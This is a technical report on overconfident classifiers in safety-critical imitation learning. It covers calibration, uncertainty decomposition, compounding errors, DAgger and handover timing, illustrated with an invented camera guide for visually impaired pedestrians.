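# Overconfident classifiers in safety-critical imitation learning, and what uncertainty estimates can guarantee

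## How a classifier learns to control a machine, and what its confidence means

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by showing it what an expert did in each situation. Engineers use it for tasks that people can easily demonstrate but struggle to write down as rules, such as driving or picking up a cup. A learning algorithm uses recordings of the expert to produce a policy, which is a function that turns what the machine observes into an action. An early system, ALVINN, steered a van in the late 1980s with a neural network that had learned from human driving. Researchers have since applied the method to cars, drones, robot arms and aids for blind pedestrians. In most of these uses, a wrong action can injure someone, so it matters whether the machine gives any warning before it makes a mistake.

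The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised training with recorded situations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Training picks the policy that disagrees least with the expert on the recorded data (Diaz Cabrera, 2018, *Interactive and Uncertainty-aware Imitation Learning*). It does not take into account whether the policy's actions lead to collisions or safe arrivals.

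### Control as a choice among three options

This report uses an invented example throughout: a guide device for people with poor sight. It consists of a chest camera, a small computer and an earpiece, and it gives one of three instructions: veer left, go straight or veer right. To train it, sighted people walk many kilometres wearing the camera, and software pairs each image with what the person did next. A walker's heading varies continuously, so the developers have to divide it into three classes. They might label any turn of more than ten degrees to the left as "left", any turn of more than ten degrees to the right as "right", and everything between as "straight". Steering is then a classification problem, like sorting photographs into cats, dogs and toads.

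Dividing headings into classes loses information, since a gentle drift and a sharp swerve now share a label, but it lets the model represent two separate good choices. Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of the path and the experts pass it on the left as often as on the right. A model that predicts the heading with the smallest average squared error will output the mean of the two, which points straight at the bollard. A classifier can put half its probability on each side and none on the middle.

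In *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues (2017) flew a small drone along forest trails using a network that classified whether the drone was facing left, centre or right of the trail, and whether it had drifted to one side. The labels came from the angle and position of cameras that people had taken along trails, so the system is closely related to behavioural cloning but not a pure case of it. They chose classes over a predicted angle because the labels were easier to collect and noise was less of a problem.

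Some much larger systems also choose actions by classification. A vision-language-action model takes images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) explains that models such as OpenVLA and RT-2 split each command into several dimensions and choose a value for each from a fixed list, so a single movement of a robot arm requires several classifications.

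### What the probabilities mean

For each image, the guide's network computes one score per option. The scores can be any numbers, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With scores of 2 for left, 1 for straight and 0 for right, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The guide issues "veer left", and its confidence, the probability of the option it chose, is 0.67. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities. Doubling the gaps, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, raises the confidence to 0.87 but doesn't change the instruction. A network's confidence can therefore become far too high without changing any of its choices.

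Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's actual action. If the expert did veer left in the example, the penalty is 0.41; if the expert went straight, it is 1.41. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that the expected penalty reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. So in the ideal case 0.67 has a clear meaning: among situations that look like this one to the camera, the expert veers left 67 times in 100. (Training on finite data tends to leave the figure too high.)

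That confidence describes the expert's habits, and it can be low when the likely instructions are safe or high when the instruction is dangerous. At the bollard, the ideal classifier has a confidence of only 0.5, yet both likely instructions are safe. At a kerb, the experts may have glanced sideways at the traffic, seen a gap and walked on, while the forward-facing camera recorded only an empty crossing. If they nearly always arrived during a gap, the guide learns "go straight" with high confidence, although it has no information about cars. The classifier also can't assign any probability to "none of these", because its three probabilities sum to one even in front of an open manhole that fills the whole pavement.

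Zollo and Zemel describe the same gap in robot policies, where training ties the probabilities to the immediate action and not to the final outcome of the task. They still expect some connection, because a policy in familiar surroundings should both assign high probabilities and succeed more often, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test. It seems right to treat every confidence score in this field the same way.

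### Calibration, and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1, the classifier must be right in a share p of the cases where its confidence is p:

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. A prediction usually counts as correct if it matches the label, which here is the expert's action. Zollo and Zemel instead judge correctness by whether the robot completes the whole task, so it should succeed in 80 per cent of the trials on which its confidence is 0.8. A policy that is well calibrated under one definition may be poorly calibrated under the other.

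The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose the guide makes 200 predictions on test walks. In 100 of them its confidence is 0.95 and 80 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the other 100 its confidence is 0.60 and 58 are right, so the gap is 0.02. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.085.

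The average doesn't show that nearly all of the calibration error comes from the confident group, which matters most for safety. Anyone who trusted the classifier's confidence in that group would expect 5 wrong instructions and get 20. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which reports the worst bin instead of the average. Here it would be 0.15.

The result also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Pavlovic (2025) illustrates with toy data in *Understanding Model Calibration*. In the guide example, suppose 75 of the 100 predictions at 0.60 had been right instead of 58. Each group would then have a gap of 0.15, with the 0.60 group underconfident and the other overconfident. If all 200 predictions went into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.775, and the measured error would be zero.

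A policy can have a low calibration error and still be bad. Pavlovic gives the example of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, with a confidence equal to that class's frequency. Suppose experts go straight in 70 per cent of all recorded moments. A guide that always says "go straight" with a confidence of 0.70, whatever the camera shows, has a calibration error of zero, even though it never steers its user around an obstacle. This guide is inaccurate but not overconfident. A guide can also be very accurate and still overconfident. If it is right 97 per cent of the time but always reports a confidence of 0.999, it errs thirty times as often as its confidence implies.

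Overconfidence can do harm even when nobody uses the classifier's confidence as an alarm. The forest-trail drone's steering was computed directly from its network's probabilities. Each of the network's two outputs, for orientation and for sideways offset, could contribute a turn of up to 10 degrees, in proportion to the difference between its "right" and "left" probabilities. Probabilities of 0.67 and 0.09 give a correction of about 6 degrees, while near-certainty in either direction gives almost the full 10. Smolyanskiy and colleagues changed the training penalty to discourage extreme probabilities and report that this was critical to stable flight.

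### Two kinds of uncertainty

All of these figures are averages over a set of situations, and they hold for situations of that kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data. The environment can cause it, as when a guide that learned from summer walks goes out in snow. The policy's own actions can also cause it, as when one wrong turn takes the guide to a place that no expert walk included. Diaz Cabrera points out that standard learning theory assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, and that a policy in control breaks this assumption because each action affects what the camera sees next.

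Low confidence at the bollard and low confidence in the snow call for different responses because they come from different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation itself, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and can be reduced with more of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second. One list of softmax probabilities cannot show which kind of uncertainty caused the low confidence.

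A common way to separate the two is to ask several plausible models instead of one. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the standard decomposition splits the entropy of the models' average prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models (aleatoric) + disagreement among them (epistemic)

Say two models each predict whether an expert would go left or right. If both give each side a probability of 0.5, their average prediction is also 0.5 for each side, and its entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. Each model alone has the same entropy, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one model is certain of left and the other is certain of right, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but each model alone has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The second case is more alarming for safety because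 at least one of the two fully confident models must be wrong about what the expert would do.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider almost exactly this second case and find that one school of researchers assigns it maximal epistemic uncertainty, because the models disagree completely, while another assigns it a value close to zero, because only two candidate models remain. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, so the two estimates often rank inputs in nearly the same order.

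*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much more data is collected from the same source, and that a single observation from a different source can remove it. The guide may learn nothing about ice from another ten thousand kilometres of dry pavement. Recording more of the same kinds of walks may therefore not be enough to make a policy safe.

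### When to hand over control

An uncertainty estimate can prevent harm only if something acts on it. Usually, when the uncertainty exceeds a set value, called the handover threshold, control passes from the learned policy to a human or a fallback, which is an action or controller used when the policy is not trusted. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is present. For the guide, the fallback could be an instruction to stop, perhaps with a call to a remote assistant.

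Such a mechanism can make two kinds of error. A missed failure is a failure without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm during an execution that would have succeeded. We can illustrate the tradeoff between them with the earlier 200 predictions by treating each as a complete short walk in which a wrong instruction means a failure. We define uncertainty as one minus confidence, so it is 0.05 for the confident group and 0.40 for the other.

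| Handover threshold | Failures caught | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no alarms) | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 42 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.04 (alarm every time) | 62 | 0 | 138 |

No threshold catches the last 20 failures without also stopping every successful walk, because those failures have the same confidence as the 80 successes. Better calibration would lower the confidence of all 100 walks from 0.95 to 0.80. This would be more accurate and would help someone decide whether the guide is fit for use at all, but it would not separate the failures from the successes.

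The evidence has to show whether uncertainty rises in the situations where the policy is wrong and, just as important, whether it rises early enough for someone to act before harm is done. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second towards a kerb two metres away reaches it in under a second and a half, and an alarm that sounds after they step into the road is too late.

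## Why training produces overconfident classifiers: the mathematical results

Two mechanisms make a classifier overconfident when it learns from a finite dataset. First, training can keep reducing the loss by raising confidence even after the network classifies every training example correctly. This affects predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Second, common networks extrapolate in a way that makes them overconfident on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

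### Why the penalty keeps falling after the last mistake

Take a simplified guide that chooses only between left and right. For each training image, let the margin *m* be the score of the expert's action minus the score of the other action, so that a positive margin means a correct classification. Softmax then gives the expert's action a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so the penalty is

penalty = log(1 + e^(−m))

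The penalty always falls as the margin *m* rises, but it never reaches zero. Suppose every training margin is positive. Doubling the weights and offsets in the network's last layer doubles every score and therefore every margin. This lowers every penalty without changing the guide's instructions. An image with a margin of 2 has a probability of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.127; at a margin of 4, the probability is 0.98 and the penalty is 0.018. Doubling again lowers the penalties again, so no finite set of weights minimizes them.

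If the guide gets a new image wrong with a margin of −1, the same doubling takes the margin to −2. Confidence in the wrong instruction rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the penalty would rise from 1.31 to 2.13. Training doesn't correct this because the image is not in the training set.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. They studied linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. After *t* steps the weights are

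w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is a fixed vector that defines the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights, which alone determines the decisions, converges, while their length grows without limit. By definition, ŵ gives the training examples nearest the boundary a margin of 1, so after *t* steps their margin is about log *t*, and the probability assigned to the wrong class shrinks roughly as 1/*t*. Training ten times as long therefore makes this probability about ten times smaller, without any new data.

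The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting. But the last layer of a deep classifier is usually a linear classifier of this kind, working on features that the earlier layers compute. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) gives a simple explanation of poor calibration in deep networks: when the features are separable, gradient descent often ends with very large last-layer weights, which inflate the probabilities.

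Guo and colleagues had offered the same account informally and had seen its effects. When they trained a 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 categories, the penalty on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 per cent. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network therefore also keeps the inflated probabilities. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It shrank with stronger weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights, and kept shrinking past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim causality, but the scaling argument predicts the weight-decay result.

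Small models trained on plenty of data can also be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, is overconfident even when the data come from a logistic model and the examples far outnumber the parameters. The paper also constructs a different output function, with a suitable loss, that produces underconfidence at some probability values, so the direction of the error depends partly on the output function.

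A recent result connects margins directly to the expected calibration error. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, define Q as the average of e^(−m), where the margin with several classes is the right class's score minus its best competitor's. Once a network with K classes gets every training example right,

Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

With three classes and every margin equal to 5, Q is 0.0067 and the calibration error on the training data lies between 0.002 and 0.013. As the margins grow, this error falls to zero, whatever happens on other data. On new data only an upper bound holds, and a few confident mistakes make it useless. If 5 per cent of the guide's test images have a margin of −4, Q is at least 2.7 and the bound exceeds 5, although a calibration error can't exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues saw this difference between training and new data most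 clearly with Muon, a recent training algorithm, which brought calibration error almost to zero on the training images but left the network severely overconfident on test images. Good calibration on the training walks is therefore no evidence that the guide is well calibrated on new ones.

They also tried a modified penalty that favours margins that survive small changes to the image. On a standard set of small photographs, it cut test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon, but only from 0.020 to 0.017 with an algorithm whose classifiers were already well calibrated. Accuracy didn't fall. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, alters the direction of the training steps. He proves that a simplified version of this method settles where the loss can be reduced further only by scaling up confidence, not by improving the decision boundary. The experiments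 supporting both remedies use only small image tasks, and *h-calibration* (2025) notes that training-time fixes lack compelling guarantees and have a mixed record.

### Confidence far from the training data

The second mechanism arises in networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this structure can make a classifier highly confident on inputs far from any it was trained on.

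Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't enter it again, and because their number is finite the path must eventually stay in a single region for good. From there on, the score of class *k* is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead, its lead grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. Take the guide's earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave a confidence of 0.67. If the constants a_k are zero, moving five times as far out makes the scores 10, 5 and 0, and the confidence becomes 0.993. At ten times the distance it is 0.99995. Nothing in this calculation depends on any evidence about what the right action is.

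Stated exactly, for almost every input *x* and every ε > 0 there is a factor α and a class whose probability at αx is at least 1 − ε. The theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, which covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and the usual forms of pooling.
- No two classes may have the same v_k in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement.
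- The input must be free to grow without limit.

Camera images don't meet the last condition, because pixel values lie between fixed limits, usually scaled to 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to such images, but they tested whether the effect persists in networks trained on four standard image sets. They scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, which took a median factor between 1.5 and 28.1 depending on the set, and then projected the results back into the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the projected images still received more than 95 per cent confidence. At a factor of 28, about 96 per cent of the values end up at the maximum, so the picture is close to pure white.

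The effect was milder on real photographs. A network trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories. This drop was too small to be useful. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. The theorem is a good reason not to count on the guide having low confidence in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't imply that the guide will be nearly certain on every unfamiliar street.

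Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant, can't remove the effect, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have the problem. Each score in such a network depends on how close the input is to stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities become nearly equal far from all of them. For ReLU networks, they propose adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on each one and on the nearby image that gets the highest confidence. This cut the share of overconfident projected images from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent for the animals-and-vehicles network, but only to 50.2 per cent for the one trained on house numbers. The animals-and-vehicles network's average confidence on photographs of classrooms stayed at about 0.74, so training on noise evidently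 did little for unfamiliar scenes that look like ordinary photographs.

Many newer networks, including transformers, use layer normalisation, which rescales the internal signals for each input to a standard size. These networks are not piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single layer-normalisation step keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input lies from the data. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, not the penalty that classifiers use. They also show that the guarantee depends on the training process, since some networks with layer normalisation fit the data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

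This removes the runaway growth, which is valuable for a robot whose outputs are voltages, but bounded scores can still produce extreme confidence. If every score lies between −5 and 5, the guide can produce scores of 5, −5 and −5, which give a confidence of 0.9999. When the normalisation comes just before the last layer, the size of that layer's weights limits the scores, and the training penalty keeps pushing those weights up.

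Newer models vary in calibration, and some are underconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision transformers were better calibrated than convolutional networks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that CLIP and SigLIP, two large models that match images to text, are underconfident because their raw scores give nearly uniform probabilities. It describes ordinary classifiers as somewhat overconfident under distribution shift. A developer who builds a policy on such a model therefore has to measure its calibration.

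### Why imitation data make both problems worse

Expert recordings are usually easy to fit. A ten-second walk recorded at 30 frames a second yields 300 images of almost the same scene, with almost the same label. A network with millions of weights can probably classify all of them correctly early in training, and further training then mostly inflates the scores.

Experts are also good at the task, so they rarely get into trouble. Sighted walkers seldom end up with one foot over a kerb or facing a wall at arm's length, and the recordings contain few images of such places or of how to get out of them. The guide's user may well reach them after one bad instruction. The network then has to extrapolate just when a mistake is most costly, and nothing in its training has pushed its confidence down there. (How one error leads to others is the subject of the next section.)

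The labels add a problem of their own, because each image gets exactly one. A walker who hesitated for two seconds at the bollard and then went left leaves the same label as one who never doubted it. If ten walkers had faced exactly the same image and six had gone left, the average penalty, with *p* as the probability of left, would be

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. With one walker the penalty is −log *p*, and it keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. In principle, many similar images with different labels could restore the balance. But no two images are identical, and a large network can use a shadow or a parked bicycle to tell the "left" cases from the "right" ones and then become certain about each.

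The nearest evidence comes from image labelling. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) uses 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from online workers. A classifier fitted to all the labels was more accurate and had lower calibration error than one fitted to the majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* describes earlier work in which training on each annotator's stated uncertainty improved calibration compared with training on a single combined label. Neither result involves control, where it is hard to collect many demonstrations of the same scene under the same conditions. Still, they suggest that developers should keep disagreements between experts in the data, and perhaps record hesitation, instead of reducing each scene to its most common action.

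### Averaging over many possible last layers

Standard training keeps one set of weights, even though many other sets would fit the data about as well. Bayesian methods give each set a probability and average the sets' predictions accordingly. Far from the data the sets tend to disagree, which lowers the confidence of the average. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation, but *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that, with two classes, applying it to only the last layer keeps confidence from approaching 1, however far the input is from the data.

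They describe the last-layer weights by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that measures how uncertain the weights are. If φ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, the averaged probability is approximately the two-class softmax of

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, φ grows in proportion to distance, and so do the numerator and the square root, so their ratio levels off. With one feature, a mean weight of 2 and a variance of 1, the averaged confidence at φ = 1 is 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the single best weight. As φ grows, the single weight's confidence approaches 1, while the averaged confidence never exceeds 0.96.

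A limit of 0.96 may still be far too high to trigger a handover. Raising the variance to 25 lowers both the limit and the confidence at φ = 1 to 0.65, so the guide would request help on ordinary pavement. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this tradeoff for the Laplace approximation, which obtains the Gaussian from an already trained network with little computation. They set the variance by requiring high confidence on familiar validation images and low confidence on noise.

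The proofs cover classifiers with two classes, but the guide has three. In experiments with ten classes, the last-layer method's effect on noise scaled up 2,000 times depended on the network. It cut average confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 per cent for a network trained on animals and vehicles, but only from 100 to 99.9 per cent for one trained on handwritten digits. A version that covered all the layers brought the digits figure down to 55.6 per cent, but it took 151 seconds to process the animals-and-vehicles test set, compared with 1.7 for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network. A guide that must answer several times a second could probably run only the last-layer version.

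Miani (2026) argues in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration but do not eliminate it, and that Bayesian methods still require too much computation for wide use. The Laplace approximation also tends to fit the training data poorly when its predictions are averaged. Miani attributes this to varying the weights in directions that change the network's predictions on those data. The thesis proposes varying them only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the training predictions unchanged, so that the sampled networks give similar predictions on familiar inputs but can still differ elsewhere. It reports the best calibration to date for large models, though the method's exact derivation rests on assumptions that Miani calls "arguably extreme".

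Last-layer methods have a further limit because the input enters the formula for *z* only through its features φ. If the earlier layers turn an open manhole into nearly the same features as a dark patch of asphalt, every version of the last layer will produce nearly the same output for both, and the averaged confidence will be about as high for the manhole as for the asphalt.

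## How a confident error becomes an accident: the theory of repeated decisions

One wrong instruction can lead to many more. If the guide says "veer left" where the experts went straight, its user drifts towards the kerb. The next image then shows more road than almost any image from the training walks, so the guide is more likely to be wrong again.

### How errors add up over a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, and that the guarantee for behavioural cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. Suppose a walk lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step off the safe path. Let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the average rate at which the policy's action differs from the expert's, on the states that the expert visits. Then

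J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof only has to consider the first mistake. Until then the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of state that the expert visits. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on expert states at that step. After the mistake we assume the worst, a cost of 1 for that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

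extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, one would expect 0.2 mistakes per walk if mistakes had no consequences. The bound allows 40 steps of extra cost, and about 20 if errors are equally likely at every step. Doubling the length of the walk quadruples the bound. (Diaz Cabrera notes that the original proof has inconsistencies and points to a corrected version in Ross (2013), *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*.)

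Some problems come close to the worst-case assumption that nothing goes right after the first mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own last output. With the same numbers as above, the formula for this example gives about 17.7 expected mistakes instead of 0.2.

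Ross and colleagues also saw the problem in two video games. In a racing game set on a track floating in space, a linear controller learned to steer from recorded laps driven by a human. Recording more laps didn't reduce how often it fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of getting unstuck.

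### DAgger: expert answers for the learner's own mistakes

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the policy make its mistakes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own walks.
2. Let the policy control the machine and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
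5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can keep control for a share of the time that shrinks each round. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

The guarantee uses a different error rate. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement on the states that the policy itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

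J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The bound follows from comparing two walks. In one, the policy acts for t steps and the expert finishes; in the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The walks differ only in who acts at step t, which matters only if the policy and the expert disagree there, and a disagreement makes the result worse by at most u. Going from a walk the expert controls throughout to one the policy controls throughout takes T such changes, so the total difference is at most uTε.

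If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 5, an error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps adds at most 1 to the cost. If one mistake can ruin the whole walk, u is 200 and the bound is back at 40. The bound therefore grows linearly in T only when u does not grow with T, so the expert must be able to recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. Li and Zhang (2024) found that without this assumption, a variant of DAgger only matches behavioural cloning.

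DAgger needs some other things too:

- The expert must be able to give the right answer for situations they didn't get into themselves. Someone at a desk who looks at a tilted picture of a kerb may not know what they would have done there.
- Some single policy must do well on all the pooled data. If no network of the chosen kind can, ε stays high however many rounds there are.
- The learning method must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each round's loss comes from states that the current policy visited, so a low average means that at least one of the policies does well on its own states. Ross and colleagues get this property from strongly convex losses. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so for the guide the theorem is a motivation and not a proof.
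- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the theorem requires more, of the order of u²T², when each round contains only a few walks.

Step 2 also creates a safety problem because it puts an unfinished policy in control. Diaz Cabrera objects that switching randomly between expert and learner does not ensure that the machine stays in states from which the expert can recover. Later variants use the learner's uncertainty to decide who acts, but Diaz Cabrera warns that overconfident predictions can make these fail too.

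### When cloning is enough, and when it is much worse

The quadratic bound applies to a given ε regardless of how training achieved it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a longer task may do no harm if behavioural cloning minimises the usual logarithmic penalty.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the developer has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which copies the expert exactly. The developer records 10,000 walks and keeps a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of every walk. A candidate that would go wrong somewhere on a share q of walks passes this test with probability (1 − q)^10,000. So, with 95 per cent probability, the chosen policy goes wrong on fewer than one walk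 in 1,000. T does not appear in the calculation, so the result is the same for walks of 200 steps and 2,000. Longer walks give the policy more chances to err, but the developer checks those extra steps too. Even if every bad walk adds the full T to the cost, the expected extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

The weak point is the assumption that one candidate copies the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that in practice the learner often can't represent the expert, for example because robots and people perceive different things. The guide has this problem at the crossing, where the experts glanced sideways at the traffic but the camera faced forward. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and the paper argues that it can find out which of them compound only by interacting with the environment. The racing game's linear controller probably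 couldn't represent the human's steering either, which would help explain why extra laps were useless.

These results all count disagreements, which makes sense only when the actions come from a short list. A steering angle of 4.1 degrees differs from the expert's 4.0, so a policy that outputs angles disagrees with the expert at practically every step, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the size of the error instead, and their result is much worse. They study systems in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, with a deterministic expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. For some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings of the expert has an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

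The intuition comes from a case where the learner faces one of two systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system it is. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any policy that does imitate the expert will amplify its own small errors in one of the two systems.

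Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. Ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions in a row before observing the system again. Random actions and no action both beat every learned policy, because the system settles on its own. They also proved that ordinary cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. For unstable systems, no method that uses only recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

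The guide has three instructions, so it is on the safer, discrete side of this divide. Policies that choose each movement from a fixed list are too, at least formally. These are worst-case results about constructed systems, so they don't predict how a particular robot will behave, but they make it hard to argue that a small error on test data is enough for safety.

### States from which nobody can recover

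Everything in DAgger's guarantee depends on how much one mistake can cost, and this varies from place to place. Diaz Cabrera divides the possible states into three regions:

- The optimality region contains the states that the expert visits.
- The recoverability region contains the states from which the expert could get back to the optimality region in a finite number of steps.
- The uncertainty region contains everything else.

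The last of these names is misleading because the definition refers only to what the expert can do, not to any uncertainty estimate. A network can be very confident in that region. Familiar, recoverable and unrecoverable would be clearer names for the three regions.

The definition of recoverable is also too broad for a safety mechanism. By this standard, a user who steps into traffic and gets back to the pavement unhurt was in a recoverable state. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses a stricter test, under which an action is safe if at least one way of continuing avoids every collision, whatever the other road users do. Even this test assumes that something can carry out the continuation. For the guide, a state is recoverable if its actual fallback can still prevent harm. A companion holding the user's arm can recover from states in which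 a spoken "stop" comes too late.

An alarm is useful only if the fallback takes effect while the state is still recoverable. Measured from the wrong action, this gives a time budget:

detection delay + takeover delay < time to the unrecoverable state

The detection delay runs from the wrong action to the alarm, and the takeover delay from the alarm until the fallback takes effect. The earlier pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres a second towards a kerb two metres away. If stopping takes 0.6 metres, the state becomes unrecoverable after 1.4 metres, or one second. Suppose the guide processes five images a second, and playing the word "stop" and reacting to it takes 0.8 seconds. If the guide waits for three uncertain images in a row, the alarm comes at 0.4 seconds at the earliest and the pedestrian stops too late. An alarm on the first uncertain image leaves 0.2 seconds to spare but causes more false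 alarms. A remote assistant who first has to look at the picture would respond too late.

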